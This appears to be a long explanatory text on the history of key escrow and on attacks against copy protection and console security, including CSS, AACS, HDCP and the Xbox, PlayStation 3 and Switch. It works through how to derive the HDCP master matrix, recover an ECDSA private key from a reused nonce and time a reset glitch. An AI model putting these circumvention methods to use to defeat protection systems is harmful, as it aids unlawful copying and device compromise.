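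Micali let users choose their own keys so that they would not have to trust the government's. Joseph Kilian, a researcher at NEC, realised that criminals could use this freedom to hide a second key inside the first. Kilian and Leighton (1994) explain the attack in *Failsafe Key Escrow*. The user prepares an official pair of keys, P and S, and a shadow pair, P′ and S′, chosen so that anyone can derive P′ from P by a simple published rule. He then escrows S as required, and it passes all the trustees' checks.

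A friend who wants to write to him looks up P, derives P′ from it and encrypts the message with P′. The friend can encrypt the result again with P, so that it looks like normal traffic. If the police obtain S, they can remove the outer layer, but to remove the inner one they need S′, and no trustee has ever held a share of S′.

The maximum size of a shadow key depends on the cipher. A public key in RSA, another widely used system, consists of a modulus and an exponent. The user can choose the exponent almost freely and can also fix about half the bits of the modulus. A 1,000-bit modulus therefore allows a shadow key of about 1,500 bits, which can be harder to break than the official key. Diffie–Hellman allows far fewer bits, because the user has to try one secret key after another until part of the public key P has the bits he wants. Fixing 20 bits takes about a million attempts. But he can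 spread a shadow key over several official keys, and Micali had recommended giving each user many keys, each for a different period, so that wiretaps would expire.

Tom Leighton, a mathematician at MIT, proposed that the user and the authorities should choose the key together. Leighton (1994), in *Failsafe Key Escrow Systems*, sets out the steps:

1. The user picks a secret number A, gives the authorities g^A, and splits A among the trustees in shares they can check.
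2. The authorities pick a random number B and set the public key to g^A × g^B, which equals g^(A+B).
3. They tell the user B, and the user's secret key becomes A + B.

In the small example above, A could be 13, which gives 21. If the authorities choose B = 5, which gives 20, the public key is 21 × 20 = 420, or 6 after division by 23. The secret key is 13 + 5 = 18. The user can't prepare a shadow key in advance because he can't predict B, and the authorities can't work out the secret key because they don't know A. The random B also protects a careless user who picks his birthday as A. In their joint paper, Kilian and Leighton have the authorities commit to B before they see g^A, so they can't adjust it afterwards.

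Even then, a user could hide information elsewhere in the public directory, for example by registering his name as "John" followed by a long string of digits. Leighton also accepted that two criminals could always use unrelated encryption. His system only ensured that the government's own directory would not help them.

### The risks of key recovery

Abelson and ten co-authors, including Blaze and Anderson, published their report in 1997 and revised it in 1998. They focused less on particular designs than on what governments wanted from all of them: access to nearly all encrypted data, within two hours, without the user's knowledge. They thought these demands created most of the danger, however the designers arranged the keys.

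For every request, a recovery centre would have to check the officer's identity, the court order and the target, and then deliver the key securely. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send requests. A thief who stole an officer's signing key could forge requests for other people's keys, and those people would not notice because the system had to hide each recovery from them. Even if several holders each kept part of a key, someone would have to combine the parts quickly for each request, and an intruder could attack that step.

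Key recovery also prevents forward secrecy, the practice of agreeing on a new key for each conversation and destroying it afterwards. A thief who breaks into a telephone with forward secrecy cannot decrypt past calls, because their keys no longer exist. A recovery system has to keep those keys or some way to recreate them.

Abelson and colleagues did not say that key recovery was impossible. They thought it was fairly easy on a small scale, and many organisations already kept spare keys to their own data. They deliberately did not assess the benefits to the police, so their report could show that the costs would be high but not that they would exceed the benefits.

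Most of the group reunited in 2015, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages and phones. By then many internet companies were adopting forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a long-term key from reading past messages. A common proposal was to encrypt each message's key a second time, for an escrow agent, but a thief who stole the agent's key could read every message ever sent under it. Many services had also begun to use one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody had altered it, so an agent who received that key could forge messages as well as read them.

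Abelson and colleagues thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. A company that gave access to the FBI could expect the same demand from China. If each country required its own key in phones sold there, its police still could not open phones that travellers brought from abroad.

### The case for access

Comey said that the FBI wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules. He argued that because intruders will exploit any weakness they find, it is safer to plan for access while designing a product than to improvise later, when there may be no way in. Cameron objected to any means of communication that the government could not read even with a signed warrant. Both were right that a warrant is of little use if nobody can carry it out.

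Some researchers have tried to reduce the risks by making access slow or expensive. *Seldom* (2024) surveys earlier designs. One would let the police decrypt a device only after holding it for hours or days. Another, called "crypto crumple zones", would require a large computation, similar to Bitcoin mining, to recover each key. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes requiring the police to get approval from a group of custodians and then find certain other people in person. Such obstacles make mass surveillance much harder, but they don't provide the fast, secret access that governments had asked for. The designers of the last scheme did not expect the police to prefer it to ordinary key escrow.

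### The wiretap figures

In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. This did not happen. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2010* lists 3,194 wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in six of them and read the messages in all six. For 2001 to 2014, the Mercatus Center (2016) counted 147 encounters with encryption in 32,539 wiretaps. Investigators could not read the messages in 15 of those 147 cases, the first of which was in 2012.

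Blaze explains in *Wiretapping and Cryptography Today* that investigators had learned to look for messages where they were not encrypted. Mobile phones encrypt calls over the air, for example, but the police could tap the calls inside the telephone company's network. When a suspected mobster, Nicodemo Scarfo, encrypted his files, FBI agents recorded his keystrokes to get the passphrase.

The latest figures are very different. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them, or 30 per cent, and could not decipher it in 486. The true numbers may be higher, because prosecutors had sent no data for 329 wiretaps. Opponents of escrow can no longer argue that encryption rarely defeats a wiretap.

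It is harder to say how many investigations fail as a result. The police may find the same evidence on a seized phone, and arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 per cent in 2025. But the figures leave out wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected encryption. Prosecutors also fill in the forms inconsistently, according to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that the FBI's Amy Hess had admitted the bureau did a "really bad job" of collecting data on the problem.

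### When intruders use the police's access

Built-in access has also been abused. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to the calls of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. They used the wiretapping functions built into one of Vodafone Greece's telephone switches. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. According to Abelson and colleagues, when the NSA examined switches built to meet American wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

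In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone companies. In November the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. A month later CISA advised people at high risk of such spying, including senior officials, to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read.

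These intruders exploited telephone networks, where the companies could already reach the calls, and did not steal escrowed keys. The cases are therefore better evidence about the safety of wiretapping systems than of key databases. The 2011 theft from the security firm RSA is a closer comparison. The thieves attacked the company's central store and took the secret "seed" keys for the small devices its customers used to log in, so they did not have to open the devices one by one.

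### Britain and the European Union

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service, keeps encryption keys on users' devices. Apple has no copy, so it cannot read the data even with a warrant. The British government gave Apple a secret order, called a technical capability notice, to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting in Britain. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the government had narrowed its demand to British users and that Apple was challenging it again.

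The government had refused to admit that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases, confirmed that one did (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

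In its April 2025 internal security strategy, the European Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 to identify ways to give police lawful access. Separately, EU governments agreed in November 2025 to drop compulsory scanning of private messages from their version of a proposed law against child sexual abuse material.

### Whoever holds the keys

Keys to other people's devices can be stolen or misused, and anyone who holds them may be ordered to hand them over. Apple avoided such an order by leaving the keys with its users, so Britain had to demand a change to the product. The possible damage grows with the number of devices each key controls and how long the holder must keep it. Keys that must be available quickly are harder to protect, because the holder cannot lock them in an offline safe or wait for several people to approve each use.

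The harm from a stolen key also depends on what the key does. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that a thief who steals a signing key can forge approvals, while one who steals a recovery agent's keys may be able to read every customer's secrets. The owner of a stolen signing key, such as a body that issues licences for AI chips, can limit the harm by replacing the key, provided the devices can be made to reject the old one. Replacing a stolen decryption key doesn't protect messages the thief has already copied.

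## Copy protection that relies on secret keys in every player

A film studio sells its films on encrypted discs, and any player that can show them must contain a working key or the means to compute one. The studio therefore has to give its keys to customers, whereas Clipper's escrow agencies could lock theirs in a safe. Pay-television companies have the same problem with their cards, but they can change their keys over the air. A disc never changes once it is pressed, and a player may never go online.

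The industry's three main systems have been CSS for DVDs, AACS for high-definition discs, and HDCP for the cable between the player and the screen. They differ mostly in what an attacker gains by extracting the keys from one device.

### DVDs and the Content Scramble System

Each DVD has a disc key, which decrypts the keys to the film. The Content Scramble System (CSS), introduced around 1996, stores 409 copies of the disc key on the disc, each encrypted with a different player key. Every player holds a small set of player keys. A player with the key for slot 213, for example, decrypts the copy in that slot and tests the result against a check value on the disc. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, Stevenson (1999) analyzed CSS using program code that someone had posted anonymously to a mailing list.

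With 409 keys for many millions of players, large numbers of players had to share each key. The studios could have left a stolen key's slot off new discs, but every player that depended on that key would have been unable to play them.

The keys were only 40 bits long. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, did not know why, since the NSA had no reason to care about films. Stevenson attributed the length to the American export rules, which had also made Clipper attractive to manufacturers. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which is few enough to try them all. Stevenson had heard from people who had done so.

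The cipher was also much weaker than its key length suggests. It adds the outputs of two simple number generators. Sixteen bits of the key set the starting point of the first generator, and the other 24 set the starting point of the second. An attacker who knows six bytes of the cipher's output can guess the first starting point, subtract what that generator would have produced, and work out the second generator's output. This takes at most 65,536 guesses, compared with about a trillion to try every key.

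CSS put keys through an extra scrambling step, but Stevenson got round this too. His program recovered a disc key from the check value alone in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. It needed no player key, so hiding the player keys better would not have helped. Anyone who did have a player key could use it to decrypt the disc key and then work out the other player keys. Every other slot held the same disc key encrypted with a different player key, so they could search for the key that produced each slot's contents.

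CSS had already failed in a simpler way by the time Stevenson published. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two other people reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the cipher and its keys, according to The IT Law Wiki. The result was a class break, a free program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs on an ordinary computer.

### A tree of keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) came out in 2006 alongside HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. It uses AES, a published cipher with 128-bit keys, and nobody has broken AACS by attacking that cipher. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from its licensing body, AACS LA, lists revoking the keys of individual compromised devices as one of the system's aims.

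Each player has a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries a media key block, a list of encrypted copies of a single media key. The player uses its device keys to decrypt one of the copies, then uses the media key to unlock the title keys that decrypt the film. To shut out a player, the licensing body issues future discs with a new block containing no copy that the player's keys can decrypt. This is hard to do without making the block very large or affecting other players.

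*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) described two solutions that both arrange the players as the leaves of a tree. The tree splits in two at each level, so with eight players it has one top node, two halves, four pairs and eight leaves. In the simpler solution, each of these 15 points gets its own random key, and each player receives the four keys on the path from its leaf to the top. While all the players are trusted, the publisher encrypts the media key once, with the top key, because every player has it.

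Suppose an attacker extracts the four keys of player 3. The publisher stops using all four and encrypts the media key three times instead:

- with the key shared by players 5 to 8;
- with the key shared by players 1 and 2;
- with the key that only player 4 has.

Each of the other seven players can read exactly one of these copies. Player 3 cannot read any.

This takes more encryptions with a larger tree. AACS gives each device a 31-bit number, enough for about two billion devices, so shutting out one of them would take 31 encryptions. AACS therefore uses the second method, in which each player can compute every key in the tree *except* those on its own path. A one-way function derives the lower keys from the higher ones. Player 3 stores one starting key for the half containing players 5 to 8, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for player 4, and computes the keys below them. To shut it out,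 the publisher encrypts the media key once, with player 3's own leaf key, which every player except player 3 can compute.

The full scheme repeats this arrangement inside every branch of the tree, so the publisher can revoke any combination of players. According to AACS LA, the scheme needs an average of 1.28 encryptions per revoked device, however many devices exist. In exchange, each player must store more keys. Naor and colleagues give the number as ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 for N players, which comes to 497 keys, or about eight kilobytes, for two billion players. They calculated that the method could revoke 250,000 devices in the three megabytes that DVD Audio discs set aside for revocation, compared with about 10,000 under the system those discs used.

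### Extracted, revoked and extracted again

AACS LA had also licensed programs that played discs on a PC, where the owner can read the memory, so attackers did not need to open any hardware. In December 2006 someone using the name muslix64 released software that could decrypt an HD DVD given its keys, and reported finding such keys in a PC's memory while a disc was playing. In January 2007 *AACS*, a series of posts from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reported that WinDVD, a popular player, left the title key in memory when it finished a disc. Websites claimed to have the keys to about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon.

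A title key decrypts only one film. On 11 February a forum user called arnezami published a processing key, which a player computes from its device keys and uses to decrypt the media key. All the discs released by then used the same version of the media key block, so this one key could be used to decrypt any of them.

On 16 April AACS LA announced that it had revoked the device keys of WinDVD and another program, PowerDVD. People who used either had to install an update with new keys before they could play new discs. The first films with the new block, the *Matrix* trilogy, went on sale on 22 May. By 17 May people had reported extracting the new keys from a preview copy, and on 23 May an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on the Princeton blog.

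SlySoft, a company in Antigua, sold a program that removed the protection, and updated the program whenever new keys were needed. At a Chaos Computer Club event in 2007, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that SlySoft was breaking media key blocks faster than AACS LA could replace them. Of the blocks issued in 2008, one lasted five days and others about six months. AACS LA was still issuing new blocks in 2022.

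The tree worked as designed. Revoked keys could not open new discs, so attackers had to keep finding new keys, which they never had to do for DVDs. But finding a new key was easy as long as some licensed player ran on an ordinary PC. Some streaming services and Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs later turned to processors that can attest to the software they are running.

### The limits of a blacklist

Revocation protects only discs that the factory has not yet pressed. Older discs still carry the old block, so a stolen device key opens them for as long as they exist. Revocation also cannot recall a film that someone has already decrypted and put online, where everybody can download the same copy.

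The licensing body also has to know which key to revoke. An attacker who publishes device keys reveals this, but he can instead publish only title keys, or a processing key, which many players can compute. In a message quoted in *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007), the cryptographer Hal Finney pointed out that a processing key gives little information about which device it came from. In 2007 this hardly mattered, because the attackers discussed their work openly on a forum.

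A more careful attacker could run a decryption oracle, a website where people submit the key block from a disc and receive its title key. The designers of AACS prepared for this by giving the licensing body a way to trace the oracle's key. As Princeton CITP explained, the licensing body can submit a fake block that only half of all devices can decrypt. If the oracle decrypts it, its key belongs to that half. A second block halves the number of possible devices again, and 31 rounds would identify one device among two billion. The method also works on an oracle with several keys, but it takes longer. It works less well if the attacker answers only people he trusts.

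Even when the licensing body knows which key has been compromised, it may be better off not revoking it. A Princeton CITP post described an attacker who keeps his device keys secret and releases a few title keys each week. If the licensing body revokes his device keys, he has no more reason to hide them and can publish them, letting anyone decrypt every disc released up to that point. If it does nothing, he keeps leaking a few films, but most of the old ones stay protected. A sensible attacker would therefore release title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation. The argument depends on how much old films are worth. If a film earns most of its money in its first weeks, as one reader of the post suggested, the studios should revoke at once, and AACS LA did revoke in April 2007.

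### HDCP and the secret matrix

A player has to send the picture to a screen, even if its keys are secure. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts the picture on the cable. It also lets the player check that the device at the other end is licensed, because licensed screens are not supposed to make copies.

Any player has to work with any screen, including models that did not exist when it was made, and the two must agree on a key without outside help. The first version of HDCP solved this with linear algebra, using a method similar to one that the cryptographer Rolf Blom had published in the early 1980s. The licensing authority keeps a secret symmetric matrix S, a square grid of numbers in which each row is the same as the corresponding column. Each device gets a public list of numbers, the vector v, and a private one, u, which the authority computes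 as u = Sv.

A small example uses a 2×2 matrix and keeps only remainders modulo 17:

S = [[3, 5], [5, 2]]

Player A has the public vector v_A = (1, 0) and screen B has v_B = (1, 1). The authority computes their private vectors:

u_A = Sv_A = (3×1 + 5×0, 5×1 + 2×0) = (3, 5)

u_B = Sv_B = (3×1 + 5×1, 5×1 + 2×1) = (8, 7)

When someone connects them, A and B exchange their public vectors. Each multiplies the other's public vector by its own private one, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

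A computes v_B·u_A = 1×3 + 1×5 = 8

B computes v_A·u_B = 1×8 + 0×7 = 8

Both devices now have the key 8, which neither sent over the cable. Their keys always match because S is symmetric, so v_B·u_A = v_B·(Sv_A) = v_A·(Sv_B) = v_A·u_B.

Now suppose an attacker extracts the private vectors from both devices. Since v_A is (1, 0), u_A is simply the first column of S, (3, 5). Since v_B is (1, 1), u_B is the sum of the two columns. Subtracting the first column from it gives the second:

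(8, 7) − (3, 5) = (5, 2)

The attacker has all of S and can make keys for devices the authority never licensed. If he invents a screen C with the public vector (2, 3), its private vector is (3×2 + 5×3, 5×2 + 2×3) = (21, 16), or (4, 16) modulo 17. When the fake screen is connected to player A, it computes 1×4 + 0×16 = 4. Player A computes 2×3 + 3×5 = 21, which is also 4 modulo 17, so it accepts the screen.

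One device would not have been enough, because A's private vector reveals the first column of the grid but not the last number. Two devices with the same public vector would not have been enough either.

### From 40 devices to the master key

In the real system, each device has 40 private keys of 56 bits each and a public vector of 20 ones and 20 zeros. Instead of multiplying, a device just adds up its own 20 keys in the positions where the other device's vector has a one, modulo 2⁵⁶. Intel's designers wanted HDCP to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip, which left little room for conventional public-key encryption.

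In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the keys of about 40 devices would reveal the master secret, just as two do in the small example. The calculation would take seconds on a desktop computer. The 40 devices' public vectors have to be different enough from one another. In simulations, a random set of 40 met this condition about 30 per cent of the time, but 44 devices included a suitable 40 in 94 per cent of cases, and 50 devices almost always did. An attacker could check whether the vectors were suitable before opening any device, because devices send their public vectors to anyone who requests them.

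An attacker could get the private keys by taking apart 40 devices or programs, or by buying them. The licence let a manufacturer buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, or $1.60 each. At that rate, fifty sets cost $80. As Crosby and colleagues put it, the authority was selling a large part of its master secret to every licensee.

HDCP also had a blacklist. A player had to refuse any screen whose public vector was on it, and the authority could add a vector if the matching keys leaked or if the National Security Agency asked. Blacklisting works against a single leaked device because the attacker cannot make new keys, but someone with the master secret can replace each blacklisted key with a new one. Crosby and colleagues also described a fake screen that sends the player's own public vector back to it and computes the matching private keys on the spot. The authority could block that screen only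 by blacklisting the player.

The researchers considered having the authority sign each public vector so that devices would reject invented ones, but an eavesdropper could still have computed the private keys of any two real devices from their public vectors. The sound alternative was standard cryptography, which they thought would fit into fewer than 30,000 gates, though the designers' limit was 10,000.

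The warning had little visible effect. Five years later, Hollywood was still relying on HDCP as it had planned to in 2001, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006). On 13 September 2010, someone posted a grid of numbers on Pastebin. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported that Intel confirmed three days later that the grid was the master key, and that the company was investigating how the key had got out.

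Intel had tested the numbers and found that they produced working device keys, but it still expected HDCP to remain effective. According to TechSpot, Intel told reporters that several hundred licensees would go on using the system and that it could take legal action against anyone who sold a device based on the leak. A news report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) also noted that a free program had been enough to defeat CSS, but that using the HDCP key would require special hardware, probably from unlicensed manufacturers.

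Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* said HDCP no longer provided effective security, but expected consumers to notice little and mainstream manufacturers to keep buying licences. The post described HDCP as "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". Intel's response supports this view, since it relied on the licensees and the courts and hardly at all on the cipher. Version 2 of HDCP uses a different method of agreeing on keys, so the leaked matrix does not break it.

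### Recording the picture

A pirate can copy a film without the keys by recording what the player shows. In July 2006 people found that some licensed Blu-ray and HD DVD player programs let a user save a perfect copy of any frame with the Print Screen key. A script could in principle have done this for every frame of a film. The software makers fixed this with updates, but the players still had to display the film, so someone could still record the picture.

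Recording the film from the cable is less convenient than decrypting the disc, because the cable carries the video uncompressed. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 24 frames a second, a two-hour film comes to about 1.07 terabytes, more than twenty times the capacity of a 50-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. The pirate has to compress it again, which loses a little quality. Encryption also can't stop someone from pointing a camera at the screen, though that loses much more quality.

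AACS can help trace pirated copies through the picture itself. A disc can contain several versions of certain short passages, with differences as small as a twinkle in a character's eye or a slightly different camera angle. Players with different keys show different combinations of these versions. Someone who finds a pirated copy can compare the passages and narrow down which player it came from, even if the pirate recorded it from the screen. In a talk at the Chaos Computer Club event, the EFF pointed out that this identifies a person only if the seller knows who bought the player, and that a group of pirates can combine recordings from several players, perhaps in a way that implicates somebody else.

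### Anti-circumvention law

The studios had expected people to break their copy protection, and US law already prohibited it when they did. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits distributing tools for doing so, whether or not anyone uses them to make illegal copies. People who break the law wilfully and for profit face criminal penalties. A repeat offence can bring a fine of up to $1 million or ten years in prison, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002).

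Eight studios used section 1201 to sue people who had posted DeCSS on the web, including Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine. The judge ruled for the studios in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000), and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001. According to USENIX's lecture slides *UNIVERSAL v. CORLEY*, the courts treated CSS as an access control, so it is technically illegal to bypass it even to watch a DVD bought in a country with a different region code.

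The software remained available after the ruling. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, and the developers of the free VLC media player still maintain a library for decrypting DVDs, which they last updated in July 2026. Legal demands also failed to suppress the AACS processing key. In the spring of 2007, AACS LA's lawyers demanded that websites remove it. When the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key, its users reposted it so many times that the site gave up. By the end of that week, a Google search found almost 700,000 pages with the key.

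Section 1201 works better against companies. A manufacturer that wants to sell players in American shops is easy to find and has something to lose, so it buys a licence and accepts the conditions, including limits on which outputs a player may have. Intel was counting on this kind of enforcement in 2010.

The law also deterred people who might have given the industry useful warnings. The cryptographer Niels Ferguson found weaknesses in HDCP in 2001 but did not publish them because of the DMCA. Crosby did publish, but wrote in a personal statement that he did not expect to analyse more such schemes unless the law changed.

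## Game consoles and graphics cards locked to approved uses

A game console's lock depends less on secrecy than DVD copy protection does. The console holds only a public key, which it uses to check the maker's signature on each program. The private key stays at the company, so an owner who wants to run other software has to obtain that key or bypass the check.

*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains that Microsoft subsidised the first Xbox and made its money on games. The company therefore wanted to lock out copied games, unlicensed programs and Linux, a free operating system that would have turned the console into a cheap PC. Using a single lock against all three simplified the design, but it also gave software pirates, hobby programmers and Linux enthusiasts, who otherwise had little in common, a shared reason to break it.

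### From fixed code to a running game

The Xbox 360, launched in 2005, is a good example of secure boot in practice. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* lists four steps in the latest version of its software:

1. A program fixed in the processor reads the first loader from a flash memory chip, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature.
2. The first loader decrypts the second and checks its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file.
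3. The second loader sets up the main memory, then decrypts the third loader and checks its hash.
4. The third loader sets up the rest of the hardware and starts the system software.

The Xbox 360's system software includes a hypervisor, a small program with more authority than the operating system. According to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, only the hypervisor can load a new program, and it first checks the program's signature. It also never lets a program write to memory that holds running code.

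An owner might still attach wires to the memory chips and change a program after the console has checked it, so the processor encrypts code in memory with random keys that change at every start. For the hypervisor and its data, it also keeps a 16-bit checksum of every 128-byte block. The checksums fill 64 kilobytes inside the processor, enough to cover four megabytes of memory. Clipper's checksum was also 16 bits long, and Blaze could test thousands of guesses against it, but on the Xbox 360 a wrong guess halts the processor, and restarting changes the keys.

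The processor also contains 768 tiny fuses that it can blow but never restore. Some hold a key unique to that console, and others record which old versions of the software the console must not run. Without that record, an owner could reinstall an old version with a known flaw, much as Skorobogatov restored old copies of the iPhone's memory.

### The first Xbox: a key read from a wire

The security of the first Xbox, launched in 2001, depended on a 512-byte program hidden in a support chip. The program held a 128-bit key for decrypting the next loader, and every console had the same key. Microsoft had chosen a standard Intel processor to save money, so the program had to travel to the processor over wires on the circuit board, and it travelled unencrypted. Steil reports that the developers thought nobody could tap such a fast connection.

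Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, describes how he found the key as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Opening the chip would have been slow and expensive, and tapping the main memory would have meant connecting to at least 128 wires, so he tapped the link from the support chip, which had only ten signals. Instead of buying a commercial analyser for over $25,000, he soldered a small circuit board to the wires and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip. He did not know where the key was in the recording, so he tried each run of 16 bytes until one decrypted the loader. The work took three weeks of his spare time and cost about $50 per board.

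Anyone with the key could encrypt a replacement loader that the console would accept, because the hidden program checked only whether the last four bytes had decrypted correctly. Microsoft's engineers seem to have assumed that a change anywhere in the file would garble everything after it, but their cipher, RC4, decrypts each byte independently. Companies soon sold chips that changed the console's start-up software, and owners could fit some of them in minutes without soldering.

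Microsoft scrapped thousands of support chips and made new ones with a different key and an extra hash check. Members of the Xbox Linux Project, which Steil represented, extracted the new program within two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. They grounded one processor pin, which made the processor start from an address one megabyte lower, in ordinary flash memory instead of the hidden program. The new hash also had a known weakness, since flipping two particular bits in the same 32-bit word left it unchanged, but Microsoft did not scrap the chips a second time.

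Microsoft also had trouble revoking flawed software. The program that displayed the Xbox's menus had a bug in the way it read fonts, which let hackers run their own code. Microsoft fixed the bug, and when people reinstalled the old version, it made newer consoles refuse that version. Hackers switched to a second program with the same bug, and Microsoft blocked that too. They then found the bug in a third program, which Microsoft could not block without breaking games because it came on every game disc that supported online play.

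Huang recommended replacing the shared secret with a digital signature, which would have made tapping the wire much less useful. But a signature check would not fit into the support chip's 512 bytes, and more space cost money. The Xbox 360 had 32 kilobytes for its fixed program, inside the processor.

### The PlayStation 3: a repeated number

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and for about three years nobody seriously breached its security. The console's private signing key never left Sony, but in December 2010 *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) showed that anyone could calculate it from signatures Sony had published.

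The group first needed to decrypt Sony's software to see the signatures. A USB device called PSJailbreak had already taken over the console's operating system that year and let people play copied games. The hypervisor was still intact, but it offered little protection because it did not check that only signed programs ran. The group then attacked the loaders, which ran in an isolated part of the processor. A loader copied a list of revoked programs into its private memory, but took the length of the list from the list itself. An attacker could therefore supply an overlong list that overwrote the loader's code, which gave the group a way to get the decryption keys.

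The signatures used ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. For each one, the signer needs four numbers:

- z, the hash of the program;
- d, the private key;
- k, a new random number, which the signer keeps secret;
- r, which the signer computes from k and publishes.

The signer then publishes a second number, s:

s = (z + rd)/k

All the arithmetic is modulo the group order, a large number fixed by the choice of curve, so division means multiplying by an inverse. Someone who sees a signature knows z, r and s, but can't solve a single equation for both k and d. A second signature normally doesn't help, because it uses a new k.

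Sony used the same k every time. The value of r was therefore also the same, and two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns:

s₁ = (z₁ + rd)/k

s₂ = (z₂ + rd)/k

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

The attacker puts k back into the first equation to get the private key:

d = (s₁k − z₁)/r

Suppose the private key d is 7, the repeated k is 5 and r is 4. Two programs with hashes 12 and 2 get the signatures (12 + 4×7)/5 = 8 and (2 + 4×7)/5 = 6. An attacker who sees only the hashes, the signatures and r can compute k = (12 − 2)/(8 − 6) = 5, and then d = (8×5 − 12)/4 = 7. Real values are far too large to guess, but the calculation takes the same two steps.

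Once someone published the key, it worked on every console without further work. Sony could update most stages of the start-up process, but not the two earliest loaders, and bushing and colleagues considered the chain broken for every console already sold. In January 2011 the hacker George Hotz published a key for one of the fixed loaders, and Sony sued him. The mistake was in software that Sony ran on its own premises, and nobody had broken the elliptic-curve mathematics or opened a chip.

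### The Xbox 360: a pulse at the right moment

Two versions of the Xbox 360's hypervisor from late 2006 had a serious bug. When a program called one of its numbered functions, the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of the number but then used all 64. An attacker could put a permitted number in the lower half and use the upper half to direct the hypervisor to unprotected memory. Microsoft fixed the bug and blocked the two versions.

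In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli released an attack that needed no software bug. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* explains how it works on the older consoles. The attacker puts an altered loader, which should fail its hash check, in the flash memory. A small added chip slows the processor and waits for the hash comparison to begin. Around 62 per cent of the way through, the chip sends a 100-nanosecond pulse down the wire that normally restarts the processor. The pulse is too short to cause a restart, but it disturbs the processor enough that the comparison often returns a match and the console runs the altered loader.

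Engineers call such deliberate glitches fault injection. This one worked about one time in four, so the hackers changed the console's power controller to keep restarting the console until an attempt succeeded. This takes four attempts on average, and no more than ten about 94 per cent of the time. Encrypting the memory did not stop the attack, because the processor itself had accepted the wrong program.

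Microsoft could not remove the hardware flaw with an update. On the newer, slimmer consoles, the attack targeted the first loader, which did not check the fuses for revoked versions, so Microsoft could not stop people from using it. A later update gave the older consoles a similar start-up process, and for almost six years their owners had to use a slower version of the attack that could take several minutes. According to Positive Labs, hackers improved the attack by finding a more stable way to slow the processor, and then a way to send the pulse from the console's own power controller, without an added chip.

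Each owner still had to modify their own console, so m in the cost formula never fell to zero as it did for the PlayStation 3. A software exploit took much longer to find. Nearly 20 years after the launch, icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* described one that gave full control of the hypervisor.

### The Nintendo Switch: a mistake in permanent code

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra processor. The processor has a recovery mode that accepts programs over a USB cable if they carry a valid signature. Temkin (2018) found in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that an owner could take control of the processor before it checked the signature.

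The fixed start-up program loads the whole incoming program into memory before checking its signature. Meanwhile, it answers routine requests from the computer at the other end of the cable, including one for the device's status. The status is only two bytes long, but the request also gives a maximum answer length of up to 65,535 bytes, and the start-up program mistakenly copied that many bytes of its memory. As a result, data the owner had just sent overwrote the area of memory that records what the processor should do next. The processor then ran the owner's program and never finished the signature check.

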